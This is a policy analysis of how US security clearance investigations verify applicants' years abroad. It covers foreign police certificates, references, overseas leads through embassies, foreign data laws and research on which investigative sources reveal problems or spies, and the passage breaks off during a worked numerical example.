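Much therefore depends on how carefully the notary works. An American notary mostly checks who is signing. A Chinese notary must verify the applicant's claims before issuing a certificate, according to the U.S. State Department. In a 1984 immigration case over an adoption, published by the U.S. Justice Department, State Department officials advised that Chinese notarial certificates carry some weight but don't settle the matter alone, particularly when other evidence contradicts them. That is still a sensible rule for an adjudicator. A certificate is much stronger when an independent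 source supports it, such as a former classmate or an old visa application.

### Canada's approach

Canada makes applicants collect the evidence about their years abroad themselves. Its Contract Security Program, which screens people who work on government contracts, requires five years of verifiable history for reliability status, the basic level, and ten for a Secret clearance. Applicants must account for every country where they lived for six consecutive months or more.

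The Government of Canada's *Out-of-country verification scenario* describes an invented employee, John Smith, who needs police certificates because he has lived in the United States, Belgium and Saudi Arabia. He gets his American certificate by sending his fingerprints to the FBI. His Belgian certificate is in Flemish, so he has a certified translator in Canada put it into English or French. Saudi Arabia refuses to give him a certificate, so his employer's security officer sends the government proof of the refusal and asks which other documents it would accept. Smith must also be ready to prove that he worked or studied in each country.

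The screening can't begin until all these papers arrive. Officials then try to validate them and judge how reliable the issuing country's documents are. If contacting a foreign authority would endanger an applicant, the program can waive the police certificate and ask for something else. But if officials still can't account for the time abroad, they deny the clearance. Canada's published rule is stricter on this point than the American one, which lets an agency record a deviation and grant eligibility anyway.

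The Canadian method has advantages over sending investigators for the records. A police force that would ignore a letter from a US agency may issue a certificate to its own former resident within weeks. The applicant speaks the language and knows which office to visit. The request also doesn't have to reveal the clearance, because emigrants often need police certificates for visas and jobs.

The main drawback of the Canadian method is that the evidence passes through the applicant's hands, whereas verification means confirming a statement from a source the applicant does not control. A dishonest applicant could forge a certificate or, with less risk, choose a type that omits unfavorable information, such as Britain's basic disclosure. Canada guards against forgery by requiring contact details and, where necessary, original documents. But contact details help only if someone answers, so the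 program still needs some foreign cooperation to catch a good forgery.

The applicant will also never supply some of the most useful evidence. For example, an investigator who visits a former workplace might meet a colleague who remembers a missing laptop, and no applicant would mention that colleague in the documents they submit.

The burden is also very uneven. A researcher from Toronto needs fingerprints and a form, but for one from Chengdu, the notary may require a personal visit or mail the certificate only to an address in China. Relatives can sometimes apply instead. If they can't, the researcher would have to travel to China, where the authorities may target US citizens of Chinese heritage, according to a U.S. State Department travel advisory (2026). A US agency that copied the Canadian rule would need a generous version of that rule's safety exemption.

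### References who knew the applicant abroad

Records can establish that an applicant worked at a Shanghai bank for three years, but investigators have to rely on references to learn whether the applicant drank heavily, lied to customers or had questionable associates.

A reference's answers are useful only if that person saw the applicant regularly during the period in question. A brother in New Jersey who heard about the applicant's job in Shanghai over the phone is repeating what the applicant told him. References should also be independent of the applicant, which is presumably why investigators must find some of them themselves for a Top Secret clearance.

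The people who can serve as references for an applicant's years abroad are mostly foreign nationals who still live there. No written policy seems to prohibit listing them. Sean Bigley, a former investigator who later practiced clearance law, looked for one and wrote in ClearanceJobs in 2022 that neither the SF-86 nor any government policy he knew of settles the question. He still advises against listing them because he worries that the applicant would be letting foreigners know about a future clearance, and one of them might try to exploit it. He recommends choosing a US citizen wherever possible, such as a friend who comes over every week to watch football instead of the neighbor with a green card.

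This is reasonable advice for an applicant who wants to avoid trouble, but it can weaken the investigation, because the neighbor sees who comes and goes every day while the friend visits only on Monday nights. Bigley also notes that investigators don't usually ask references about their citizenship, so the choice of reference may matter less than applicants fear.

William Henderson, the former investigator who advised the Americans at Oxford, told ClearanceJobs that a foreign national's recommendation that someone should get a clearance is "kind of worthless". He may well be right about recommendations, because a manager in Taipei has little basis for judging who should see American secrets. But the same manager can say whether the applicant worked there from 2021 to 2023 and left on good terms, and a report that the applicant was fired for stealing would be useful whatever the manager's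 nationality. Henderson's more practical objection is that investigators may have no way to interview the manager.

Talking to an American investigator could also put the reference at risk. In the same advisory, the State Department warns that China's national security, counterespionage and data laws give officials broad discretion to detain or question foreigners, even over ordinary business or research. A Chinese citizen who answers a US official's questions about a former colleague has no foreign embassy to call for help. The department also says that people who take part in an unauthorized deposition in China for an American court case could face arrest, detention or deportation.

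A background interview is not a deposition, and neither warning describes a case in which a reference was harmed. Still, a former classmate in Beijing who thinks someone may be listening will probably refuse to talk or say only pleasant things, leaving the investigator with a completed interview that contains almost no information. It also seems wrong to expose people to a risk of harm for someone else's job, especially when they may not understand what they are agreeing to.

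### Finding witnesses within reach

The usual solution is to look for people who knew the applicant abroad and have since left. In a 2026 article for ClearanceJobs, Henderson advises applicants to list these people in the optional comment fields of the electronic questionnaire, with former colleagues in the employment section, classmates under schools, and roommates or neighbors under residences. For each person, the applicant should give full contact details and say how often they met and between which dates. Together, these people should cover as much as possible of the applicant's time at each job, school and address.

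The hypothetical applicant from Texas, who spent 2023 to 2025 at a company in Singapore, might put together a list like this:

| Person | What they saw | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| American colleague, now in Seattle | Her work, most days for 14 months | Left before she did |
| Indian roommate, now studying in Boston | Her home life for the last year | A close friend |
| American friend still in Singapore | Dinner about twice a month | Reachable only by phone or video |
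| Sister in Houston | Nothing directly, but they spoke every week | Knows what she was told |

If the colleague was there for the first 14 months and the roommate for the last 12, someone within reach of an investigator can describe every month of the two years. That should prevent a complete lack of coverage, although neither knew her both at work and at home. The sister could confirm that the calls came from Singapore and that the stories were consistent at the time, but she is a last resort. Henderson says investigators can use friends and relatives in the United States to back up an applicant's account "in a pinch", and he suggests people going abroad stay in close touch with them for this reason.

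People who knew the applicant abroad and now live in the United States matter a great deal when the applicant is a naturalized researcher, who may have few American acquaintances from those years. Graduates of strong technical universities in India, China and Iran often emigrate, so a researcher may have old classmates in California or Massachusetts. An investigator can meet them in person and ask who else knew the applicant. They might name a classmate whom the applicant didn't list and who is less of a friend. The investigator then relies less on references the applicant chose.

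Emigrated classmates are also limited as references, because they mostly know about student life and may have left the country before the applicant took a first job there. Those whose parents still live in Tehran or Beijing may be nearly as careful about what they say as the people who stayed. Classmates also tend to share the applicant's degree and reasons for leaving, which may make them sympathetic to the applicant.

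Investigators could in principle reach everyone else by phone or video call. Henderson writes that they have often interviewed references this way in recent years and still do, though less often. But he has never seen an investigation report that included a phone interview with a reference living in a foreign country. He thinks a US citizen overseas, like the friend in Singapore, might be an option.

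His experience is one person's and may not reflect what every agency does. There are sensible reasons for caution, however. The applicant usually supplies the phone number, so the investigator has to confirm who is on the line, which is harder without visiting a workplace or inspecting an identity card. The call may not be private. And if the person who answers is a foreign citizen in their own country, that country's government may not allow the investigator to question them.

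## Overseas leads and the limits of foreign cooperation

When nobody in the United States can describe an applicant's years abroad, the investigating agency can try to have a US official in the other country look into them. Such an overseas lead usually has to go through a second US agency and an embassy, and the foreign police force or employer may then refuse to answer or not be legally allowed to.

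Suppose an American researcher worked at a bank in Toronto from 2021 to 2024, then moved to California and applied for a Top Secret clearance. DCSA wants to know whether he has a police record in Canada and why he left the bank.

### From the case manager to Toronto and back

The case manager first looks for a way to do the work in the United States. If the researcher's old supervisor has since moved to Chicago, an investigator can interview her there. If she is still in Toronto, both the interview and the police check become overseas leads.

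Such leads often go to the State Department, whose Bureau of Diplomatic Security protects American embassies. According to a State Department job notice, the bureau conducts overseas investigations for other federal agencies as well as for the department. *12 FAM 220 Investigations* (2003) describes the procedure, but it is from an old edition of the department's manual, so some details have probably changed.

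Under that manual, an office at the bureau's headquarters had to authorize any request from another agency that involved interviews, employment verification or other inquiries in the field. The office did not usually count a routine check of police or credit records as an investigation, so the police check might have needed less approval than the interview. The bureau "may honor" such requests, so it could also decline them. It made separate agreements with some agencies. One, in the State Department's *12 FAM 450 Security Support Agreements* (2004), required USAID, the foreign aid agency, to schedule all its overseas personnel investigations through the bureau.

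The lead can wait at headquarters if the paperwork is incomplete. Once the paperwork is complete, headquarters sends the request to the regional security officer, who runs security at the embassy. According to the State Department's *12 FAM 420*, the personnel security office had its own restricted channel for telegrams, so few other people at headquarters could read them.

The lead can be delayed again at the embassy, where the regional security officer also has to protect people, buildings and secrets from spies, criminals and terrorists, sometimes in several countries. The officer can hand limited checks to a colleague at another post, and large embassies also employ local investigators who know the police and the courts. Even so, a question about someone's old job at a bank is unlikely to be urgent. GAO's 1989 audit *Embassy Security* found that the nine posts visited generally gave background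 investigations a low priority. It also found that the State Department did not monitor the work and had no adequate system for tracking it. That audit is old and covered checks on the embassies' own staff, but an embassy has even less reason to hurry for another agency's applicant.

Next, someone has to contact the Canadian police, who will not answer without a written release from the applicant. The State Department inspector general's *Evaluation of the Department of State's Security Clearance Process* (2017) lists Canada, Ireland, Australia, Argentina and the city of Munich as places with this requirement. Applicants already sign general releases with the SF-86, but evidently foreign police do not always accept them. If the right form is missing, someone has to get the researcher in California to sign it before the police will search their files.

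The supervisor may be harder to reach than the police. She has no duty to talk to an American official, and the bank's lawyers may tell her to confirm only the dates of employment.

The State Department then passes the answers back to DCSA, where the case manager decides whether they are good enough. If the supervisor mentioned that the researcher left after "a disagreement", the case manager will want to know what it was about. An investigator in Ohio would have asked during the interview, but here the follow-up question has to go back through the State Department.

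### The old Defense Department system

The Defense Department once published detailed rules for this work in *32 C.F.R. Appendix I to Part 154*. The Defense Investigative Service, a predecessor of DCSA, investigated people within the United States and asked the military's investigative agencies to cover leads elsewhere.

The appendix covered special cases involving either foreign citizens who needed limited access to classified information or clearance holders about whom new questions had come up. Most of the leads in such a case might be overseas, so a military agency there could open the case itself instead of mailing everything to the service's center in Baltimore and waiting for instructions.

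The agency listed every lead on an "action lead sheet", which showed who would do what. For example, if a foreign engineer at a US base in Germany had also lived in Japan and Ohio, the agency in Germany could keep the German leads and send the others to the center in Baltimore, which would assign them and collect the results. The agency in Germany could send its own findings directly to whoever had requested the investigation, but had to tell them that the rest was still to come.

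Investigators had 50 calendar days to finish leads in the limited-access cases and 30 in the cases about people already cleared. If they could not meet the deadline, they sent what they had, with an estimate of when they would finish. These deadlines were targets and do not show how long the leads actually took. Neither deadline applied to an American seeking a first clearance.

If a source or the host country's regulations restricted the release of information, the investigator had to state the restriction clearly in the report. This is a good rule for any overseas check, because "no record found" could otherwise mean either that the police searched and found nothing or that they were not allowed to say what they found. An adjudicator should treat the first as evidence and the second as missing coverage.

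The *Department of Defense Personnel Security Program Regulation* was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in 2014, but the organization it describes no longer exists. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) took over most of the Defense Department's investigations in 2005, and DCSA took them over from OPM in 2019.

### Who can do the work today

Several kinds of US officials work abroad, but they can do very different things for a clearance investigation.

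| US officials | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| State Department security officers | Check police records, verify jobs and interview people, including for other agencies | Local law and more urgent embassy work |
| DCSA investigators | Ordinary fieldwork during visits to major US bases | They can't do the same off base |
| Military investigative agencies | Routinely took overseas leads under the old rules | Their current role in first-time clearances is unclear |
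| FBI attachés at embassies | Ask local police and security services for information | The other government decides whether to answer |

Overseas coverage has long been best on military bases. In December 2006 the State Department and OPM started a program to investigate people at US bases in England, Germany, Japan and Korea, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Federal Agencies Collaborating on Security Clearance Process* (2006). They hired 18 spouses of embassy staff. Most of the spouses took a two-week course in Pennsylvania before starting work. Because they already lived abroad, the government did not have to fly in an investigator for every case.

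OPM also sent 360 of its own agents abroad in 2007 and closed more than 24,000 international leads, according to Federal Computer Week's *Q&A with OPM's Kathy Dillaman* (2008). If those agents did all the work, each closed about 67 leads on average during a temporary trip. OPM explained that the work often took place in Defense Department facilities, where an investigator can find someone's supervisor, personnel file and neighbors within a few miles. OPM sent agents only to countries where it could provide coverage, so the total does not show how many leads it could not pursue.

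Sources disagree about how much US officials can do off base, where DCSA's own investigators cannot work. William Henderson, a former investigator, writes in ClearanceJobs that embassy staff can make limited checks in some allied countries by asking the host government. But in 2017 the State Department OIG called the department a main provider of overseas background investigations for OPM, the FBI, the Treasury, the Peace Corps and others.

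Both accounts could be right. Henderson seems to be describing what an ordinary DCSA investigator may do, while the inspector general was describing security officers who already live in the country and deal with its police. The amount of work may also be small. In fiscal year 2016, the State Department billed about $1.3 million for overseas investigations to agencies it had not previously charged, excluding its work for OPM on or near military bases, which it billed separately. An applicant who lived off base in an allied country can reasonably hope for a police check, but should not count on an embassy officer visiting the old apartment building.

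The FBI's attachés are unlikely to fill this gap. Their main job is to work with foreign police and security services, and they have no police powers abroad. The FBI, like other agencies, also used the State Department for overseas background work, so its attachés evidently did not do all of the FBI's.

An anonymous commenter in *Doing investigations overseas?*, a ClearanceJobs forum thread, wrote that intelligence agencies contact their own stations abroad about applicants who have lived there. Another commenter doubted that embassies routinely run name checks with local authorities. Neither offered evidence, but both accounts are plausible.

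Sending more investigators from Washington would not solve the problem, because they also need permission from their own government. Under current State Department rules, official travelers need "country clearance" from the chief of mission, usually the ambassador, who can refuse it or attach conditions. An ambassador handling a trade dispute might not want a visiting investigator conducting interviews.

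Investigators can check some foreign records through Interpol without visiting the country. Henderson notes that they can reach these records through the US National Central Bureau, the American office that deals with Interpol. But Interpol has only what its member countries choose to share, such as notices about wanted people, so a clean result would not rule out a theft conviction in Lyon.

### Why the other country has a say

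Under international law, a government may not exercise its powers on another country's territory without permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this principle in 1927, in a case about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship. The principle clearly prevents an American investigator from searching an office in Toronto or ordering a witness there to talk.

It is less clear whether the investigator may ask a willing person a few questions. An American would probably consider this a conversation, but the other government may consider it an inquiry by a foreign official on its soil. Switzerland, a friendly country, takes a strict view. Article 271 of its Criminal Code makes it a crime to carry out acts there for a foreign state without permission if those acts would normally belong to a Swiss authority. Whether a voluntary background interview counts could depend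 on how the investigator conducts it, so an investigator who holds one without permission may risk prosecution.

Embassy officers have permission to be in the host country, but it is limited. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires diplomats to respect local law and to conduct official business with the host government through its foreign ministry or another agreed ministry. On a military base, the host country has usually agreed in advance to let the US military manage its own personnel. Ordinary fieldwork there depends on that agreement because the base is still foreign territory.

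Even when an American official is allowed to ask for information, local law may prevent the person or institution that has it from answering. These laws differ widely, as Canada and China illustrate.

In Canada, section 8 of the Privacy Act prohibits federal institutions from disclosing a person's information without that person's consent, with some exceptions. The law covers the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which keeps the national criminal records. One exception allows an institution to share information for a lawful investigation under an agreement with a foreign government. A separate law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, generally requires banks to get consent before disclosing an employee's information.

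For the researcher who worked in Toronto, most of this depends on his signing a suitable release, after which the police and the bank may answer. The bank still doesn't have to, but he can call his old human resources department and ask it to cooperate.

In China, a company may need government approval as well as the applicant's consent to give personal information to foreign investigators. Article 39 of the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires a person's separate consent before a company sends their information abroad, and the applicant could give that consent. But Article 41 prohibits organizations and individuals from giving personal information stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without Chinese authorities' approval. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, also from 2021, applies the same restriction to data in general. A company that violates Article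 36 can be fined up to 5 million yuan in serious cases.

A lawyer could argue that these articles do not apply to background checks, because DCSA is not acting as a court or law enforcement body. But a personnel manager at a Shanghai company has little reason to test that argument for an employee who left five years ago. The manager also has to consider the Counter-Espionage Law, which since its 2023 revision has covered documents and data related to "national security and interests" as well as state secrets. Nobody outside the Chinese government can be sure what that includes, particularly for work on AI.

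An unanswered letter to a manager in Shanghai tells the adjudicator very little about the applicant, because the manager might have refused to discuss even an excellent employee.

### What allies promise each other

Allied governments can agree in advance to help with each other's investigations, but an agreement on sharing secrets does not necessarily include that commitment. The United States has agreements with many countries on protecting the classified information they exchange. Usually each government clears its own people, and the other accepts its word that they have the right clearance. An American official can rely on such an agreement to show a document to a cleared British official, but it may not help an investigator find out what an American did in Manchester.

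Some agreements and rules go further and cover help with personnel checks. For example, under Council Decision 2013/488/EU, which sets out the EU's rules for protecting classified information, authorities handling the case of an applicant who lives in another country must seek help from the authorities there. Member states must also help each other with security investigations, within the limits of their own laws.

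Such a clause gives the request a legal basis and a known recipient. If Poland is clearing someone who lives in Munich, Polish officials know that a German authority has a duty to help. But the clause does not let Polish investigators work in Munich, and it does not override German privacy law.

How much a cooperation clause helps depends partly on whom it covers. The EU rule on seeking help refers to the country where a person lives now, but the hard cases often involve people who left long ago. Other clauses may cover only the two countries' own citizens. Someone who grew up in Tehran, took a doctorate in London and then became an American might fall outside a US-British agreement like this, even for the years in London. If the agreement covers anyone who has lived in Britain, British officials could help with those years but would know little more than the Americans about the person's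 time in Tehran.

The EU rule also creates no duty to help the United States, so American investigators have to rely on the relevant bilateral agreement or on the informal liaison that Henderson describes. Where an agreement exists, the case manager should check whether it covers former residents, which records it includes and whether the applicant must sign a particular form.

These arrangements help most with countries where investigators already have other options. If an applicant lived in Britain or Canada, the police there will issue a certificate, references can talk freely and the embassy has good contacts. A country that treats the United States as a rival is much less likely to have promised to help.

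### When asking would put the applicant at risk

In some countries, an investigator should think carefully about whether to ask the local authorities about an applicant at all. Suppose an applicant grew up in Chengdu, became a US citizen and now needs a clearance to work on AI for the Defense Department. Her parents still live in Chengdu. If the US embassy asks the local police about her, it has to give them her name and date of birth, and probably an old address. The Chinese security services could easily learn that the US government is interested in her and guess that she is applying for a clearance.

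Foreign officials might already know where an applicant works, but a request from a U.S. embassy would be much stronger evidence that she has applied for a clearance than anything on her LinkedIn page. They could use that evidence to put pressure on her parents. The investigation would then have made her more vulnerable to foreign influence, which adjudicators must consider under SEAD 4.

The request can also leak before it reaches the police. Embassies depend on local employees for much of their contact with local institutions, and those employees live under the host government's laws. Overseas officials told GAO in its 1989 audit that host government pressure on foreign nationals was a potential problem.

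Even if the police reply, their answer may be worthless. If the applicant were working for Chinese intelligence, the service would want her to have a clean record. If she had angered the government, officials could invent a conviction to ruin her career. The investigator would have no good way to tell whether the answer was true, because the same government controls the records that could confirm it.

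It is often better not to send the lead to foreign authorities. The applicant can request a police certificate from the same authorities herself, which reveals less to them. If a US agency decides not to send a lead, it should record that this was its own decision, because an adjudicator may otherwise assume that the applicant failed to cooperate.

The risk varies among countries that are not close allies. Asking the police in Bangalore about an Indian-born engineer could be slow, but it would not usually expose her to the same danger. Case managers need to judge the country and the applicant's situation there, including whether close relatives still live there.

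### How much delay overseas leads cause

Officials agree that time abroad slows an investigation, but it is hard to say by how much. The State Department's *Frequently Asked Questions Security Clearance* warns of longer investigations for people who have "lived overseas for extended periods of time" without giving a figure.

The State Department tracked the time taken for individual leads in one of its two databases, but the databases contradicted each other when the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) compared them in 2017. For one Secret case, one database showed that the investigation took 42 days and the other showed 98. For another case, the same databases showed 102 and 41 days, respectively. Staff could not explain the differences. The OIG gave no separate time for overseas leads and could not determine how much overseas work the department had done for other agencies from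 2012 to 2015.

The State Department OIG has since marked its recommendation to correct the timing data as implemented. But it found problems again in the fiscal year 2019 data, according to MeriTalk's *State Department OIG Cites FY19 Deficiencies in Clearance Data Reporting*.

Other figures are poor measures of how long it takes to get an answer from abroad. The Defense Department's old 50-day target applied to a different kind of case. The slowest tenth of today's high-risk investigations take about 220 days on average, but that group also includes people with large debts, criminal records or badly completed forms.

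The 2017 report gives a rough idea of how much delay missing paperwork can cause. The inspector general reviewed 230 of the State Department's own first-time clearance cases and found that about 44 percent needed more information or a correction. These problems added an estimated 23 days, on average, before the investigation began. The estimate covers all types of mistakes, such as a missing form for a foreign-born spouse, not just problems with foreign police releases.

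The time of year can also affect how long an investigation takes, at least for State Department applicants. The department's case managers could each handle about 55 to 65 cases and still expect to meet the government's time goals. On one team, the average caseload rose from 57 in January 2015 to 137 in May, then fell to 53 in November, largely because of applications from student interns. The department gave interns priority over most other applicants because their jobs lasted only about ten weeks. Someone with a complicated history abroad who applied in the spring could have waited behind them before anyone wrote to a foreign police force.

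## How much the missing information would have revealed

If investigators can't reach an applicant's foreign employers, neighbors and police, they may miss ordinary problems such as debts, drug use or a firing, or they may miss a tie to a foreign intelligence service. Research on American cases suggests that investigators would learn about most ordinary problems anyway, because applicants disclose them. A foreign agent would disclose nothing, but such agents are very rare, and a routine check abroad would probably miss most of them.

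### What each source finds

The best evidence comes from PERSEREC, a Defense Department research center. In 1995, officials were deciding whether investigations for Top Secret clearances should cover the previous seven years or ten, and they wanted to know which sources turn up problems.

Five experienced adjudicators reviewed 1,101 files for Carney's *SSBI Source Yield* (1996). The files came from the CIA, the Defense Department, the Office of Personnel Management and the National Reconnaissance Office. The applicants were 28 or older, had not been investigated before and had at least one "issue", meaning something that raised a security concern. Carney dropped 73 cases in which the main source was not a standard part of the investigation, which left 1,028.

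The applicants themselves were by far the most productive source. The questionnaire revealed an issue in 60 percent of cases, the interview with the applicant in another 21 percent, and other people or records in the remaining 19 percent.

The table shows how often some of the other sources produced relevant information, and how often they produced something the applicant had not disclosed. Each percentage is a share of the cases in which investigators used that source.

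| Source | Anything relevant | Something undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Former spouses | 62% | 12.3% |
| Financial records | 29% | 7.2% |
| Interviews at workplaces | 24% | 5.6% |
| References the investigator found | 18% | 4.2% |
| Employment records | 14% | 3.8% |
| Local police and courts | 30% | 3.3% |
| References the applicant listed | 15% | 3.2% |
| Neighbors | 10% | 2.3% |
| FBI name check | 9% | 1.2% |
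| Birth records | 2% | 0% |
| School records | 1% | 0% |

Local police and courts had relevant information in 30 percent of cases, but the applicant had usually admitted it already. Investigators who can't search police files abroad therefore miss confirmation of what the applicant said more often than they miss new information.

The documents that are easiest to get from abroad reveal the least. None of the 909 birth record checks or 666 school record checks found an undisclosed problem, while workplace interviews did in about one of every 18 cases. A foreign-born applicant could provide many certificates and still leave the investigator without the sources most likely to reveal a problem. Birth records help establish identity, as the case of the Army translator showed, but false identities are too rare to appear in a sample of this size.

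Carney's team also looked more closely at 177 cases in which the form and interview had not supplied solid evidence of the main issue. In 45 of them, the agency refused the clearance or the applicant resigned. A CIA polygraph had produced the evidence in 20 of those 45. In the other 25, about 2.4 percent of the original 1,028 cases, other sources revealed something that led to the refusal or resignation. The true share is probably a little higher, because the team could not find ten of the files and 16 cases were still pending.

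Outside sources also show when applicants have understated a problem. In 93.3 percent of the cases that ended in denial, the applicant described the problem as less serious than other sources did. In the other 6.7 percent, the accounts agreed on how serious it was. An applicant might write that he left a bank after a disagreement, when his supervisor would have said that he falsified a loan.

### Recent years matter most

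When the applicant had not supplied the information, investigators found 51 percent of the issues by going back one year, 80 percent by going back five and 87 percent by going back seven. The standard investigation went back only ten years, so it was unlikely to find older problems.

This pattern puts the Chicago native in the earlier example, who had spent 58 of the past 60 months in Oxford, at a disadvantage, because her unchecked years are the ones in which investigators would be most likely to find something she had left out. The researcher who left Poland in 2014 does not have this disadvantage.

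An earlier study also suggests that going further back adds little. Lewis, Carney and Koucheravy (1989), in *Issues Developed in Background Investigations Conducted by Defense Investigative Service*, compared 881 ordinary background investigations with 812 "special" ones, which could cover 15 years. They found little difference in the kind or amount of information the two types produced.

References and neighbors add even less when the other sources show no problems. *Implementation of a Two-Phase SSBI-PR at DSS* (Kramer, Crawford and Richmond, 2005) describes a 2001 review of 4,721 reinvestigations of people who already held clearances. The questionnaire, the interview and the credit report together identified 87 to 95 percent of the cases with relevant information, depending on the agency, and at least 92 percent of the cases in which an agency took action.

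The Defense Security Service, which then ran these investigations for the Defense Department, tried skipping interviews with references and neighbors when no other source raised a concern. To find out what it had missed, it reopened 391 of those cases and did the interviews. They turned up relevant information in four cases, all of it fairly minor. Skipping the interviews reduced the resources needed for reinvestigations by about 22 percent.

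### How far the results apply to a life abroad

None of these studies reports separate results for people who had lived abroad for a long time. Carney gives the applicants' age, sex and type of employer, but not where they had lived. Foreign influence was the first issue listed in 151 of the 1,028 cases, so the sample included many people with foreign ties, but these could include people who had a foreign spouse and had always lived in the United States.

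Since 2012, PERSEREC has studied the vetting of people with foreign ties. An overview by PERSEREC (2020) reports that officials adopted many of the resulting recommendations, but it doesn't give figures for what each type of check finds.

Part of the older research should still apply, because the questionnaire and interview, which are investigators' most productive source, are available wherever the applicant has lived. The other results are harder to apply to applicants who have lived abroad, because the studies could count only the problems that someone found. If an employer in Lagos fired an applicant for theft and nobody called the employer, the file might contain no issue, in which case Carney's team would never have reviewed it.

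Applicants may also be less honest about places that investigators can't check. An applicant has good reason to admit an arrest in Columbus, because the police will report it anyway, but might reasonably guess that nobody will find out about one in Lagos. If so, applicants would disclose a smaller share of their problems from the years abroad than the 81 percent in Carney's sample. None of these studies tested this possibility, but it is the best reason not to use that figure to justify ignoring foreign sources.

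The results from Kramer and colleagues apply least well to newcomers. In their study, references and neighbors added almost nothing because investigators had already checked the person's employers, police records and credit, and an agency had cleared the person once before. A newcomer's file may contain none of this for the years abroad. One former roommate who can describe those years could then tell investigators more than a dozen neighbors would in an ordinary case.

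### Who has spied

The yield studies are mostly about debts, drugs and dishonesty. The best source on espionage is PERSEREC's database of Americans who spied, attempted to spy or committed related crimes. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) counts 209 of them from public sources and groups them by when they began.

| Began | People | Naturalized citizens | Had foreign relatives | No clearance at the start |
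|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 15 (22%) | 36 | 12 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 12 (16%) | 18 | 21 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 23 (34%) | 31 | 29 |

Even Herbig had trouble learning about people's lives abroad. The education of 27 people in the latest group is unknown, and 13 of them are naturalized citizens who may have gone to school in other countries.

Naturalized citizens are overrepresented on the list relative to their share of the population. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, found that they made up 17 percent of the 150 spies known at the time but only 3.8 percent of the US population in 2000. Because most of that population never has access to classified information, a fairer comparison would use the share of clearance holders who are naturalized, which neither study gives. Their overrepresentation would be much smaller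 than in the population comparison if that share were 10 percent, and larger if it were 2 percent.

The list is also a poor measure of how often the clearance system fails, because 29 of the 67 people who began in 1990 or later had no clearance. Some of those 29 helped a spouse or friend who had access, and others sold restricted equipment or reported on immigrant communities.

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh 2021), a study from the libertarian Cato Institute, counts a wider group that includes noncitizens and people who stole trade secrets from companies. Nowrasteh found 1,485 people who spied on US soil from 1990 to 2019, of whom 890 were foreign-born. More than half of the 1,485 had violated the Arms Export Control Act, often by supplying weapons to Mexican cartels. The table leaves those cases out.

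| Place of birth | Identified spies | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 296 | 1 in 25.8 million |
| All other countries | 374 | 1 in 5.3 million |
| India | 14 | 1 in 5.1 million |
| China | 121 | 1 in 614,000 |
| Iran | 60 | 1 in 168,000 |

By this measure, someone born in China was about 42 times as likely as a native-born American to be identified as a spy, but the chance was less than 2 in a million per year. People born in India, another large source of technical talent, had a rate close to the average for all immigrants.

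These rates may be too high or too low. For the foreign-born, Nowrasteh divides by the resident population plus everyone who arrived on a temporary visa, which makes the rates look lower because a tourist who stays for two weeks counts as much as someone who lives in the country all year. But prosecutors find more spies from the countries they concentrate on, and Nowrasteh notes that they may ignore spies from friendly ones. The rates also leave out spies who were never caught, and nobody knows how many there are.

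The rates also describe everyone from a country, whereas a foreign intelligence service would be much more interested in people with access to secrets. Focusing on birthplace would miss many cases, since 65 of the 276 people Nowrasteh lists as having spied for China were native-born Americans.

### Already an agent, or recruited later

A background investigation can discover that an applicant is a foreign agent only if the applicant already is one. Larry Wu-tai Chin probably was one when he joined the CIA in 1952, since he appears to have begun working for the Chinese Communists as a college student in the 1940s. He became a US citizen in 1965 and gave secrets to Chinese couriers for years before a court convicted him in 1986. A thorough investigation of his student years might have exposed him, but by 1952 the Communists controlled mainland China, so American investigators could hardly have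 gone to his college to ask about him.

Cuba recruited several of its best American agents in the United States. According to Herbig, Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University, and the next year she recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes. The two traveled to Cuba on false passports for training, which included practice polygraphs, and then made careers in the US government. Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba and spied for about 17 years. Kendall Myers also worked for Cuba before he got a clearance, and his handlers told him to look for a job that would give him one. All three got clearances even though investigators could have talked to their neighbors, professors and employers in the United States.

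Glenn Shriver's case is closer to the problem of missing information about years abroad. He was an American who had studied in Shanghai and took money from Chinese intelligence officers there. He applied to the CIA in 2007 and hid the contacts on his forms, but the authorities caught him before he got the job. A roommate in Shanghai might have noticed that he had money he couldn't explain, but a police certificate or a letter from his university would almost certainly have shown nothing.

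Most spies seem to start spying after they apply for a clearance. Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that "very few people" apply for access intending to spy, but gave no count. PERSEREC's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says there may have been no grounds to refuse many of the most damaging spies when they first applied, because people change. Spies' ages fit this explanation. Of the 67 Americans who began spying in 1990 or later, 34 were at least 40 when they started.

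Ben-Ami Kadish was born in Connecticut but grew up in British Palestine and fought for Israel's independence. He went to work at a US Army weapons center in New Jersey in 1963 and began letting an Israeli official photograph secret documents in 1979. A perfect investigation in 1963 could have revealed his attachment to Israel, but not the crime he would commit 16 years later.

The questionnaire already covers foreign ties, such as relatives or business contacts abroad, so investigators often don't need a foreign source to learn about them. Adjudicators have good reason to ask about these ties. Herbig and Wiskoff found that foreign intelligence services had recruited about 40 percent of the spies who had foreign ties, but only 6 percent of those without them.

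A few recent cases suggest that hidden pasts may be more common among spies than Herbig and Wiskoff's conclusion implies. The Washington Times (2008) reported on 11 people in PERSEREC's database who had spied since 2000. Nine had clearances, and three of those nine had concealed parts of their past or used false identities or documents when they applied. The sample is tiny, and a false past like the Army translator's does not prove that someone was already working for a foreign government. But better verification could have helped in these cases.

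### A worked example

The value of a foreign check depends on how many applicants are agents, how many of those agents it would detect and how often it would raise a false alarm. None of these numbers is known, so the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 is a concealed agent, and that a check of each applicant's foreign past flags 30 percent of the agents. It also flags 2 percent of everyone else, perhaps because a former colleague holds a grudge or two people share a name. Among 100,000 applicants, the check would flag 30 of the 100 agents and 1,998 innocent people.

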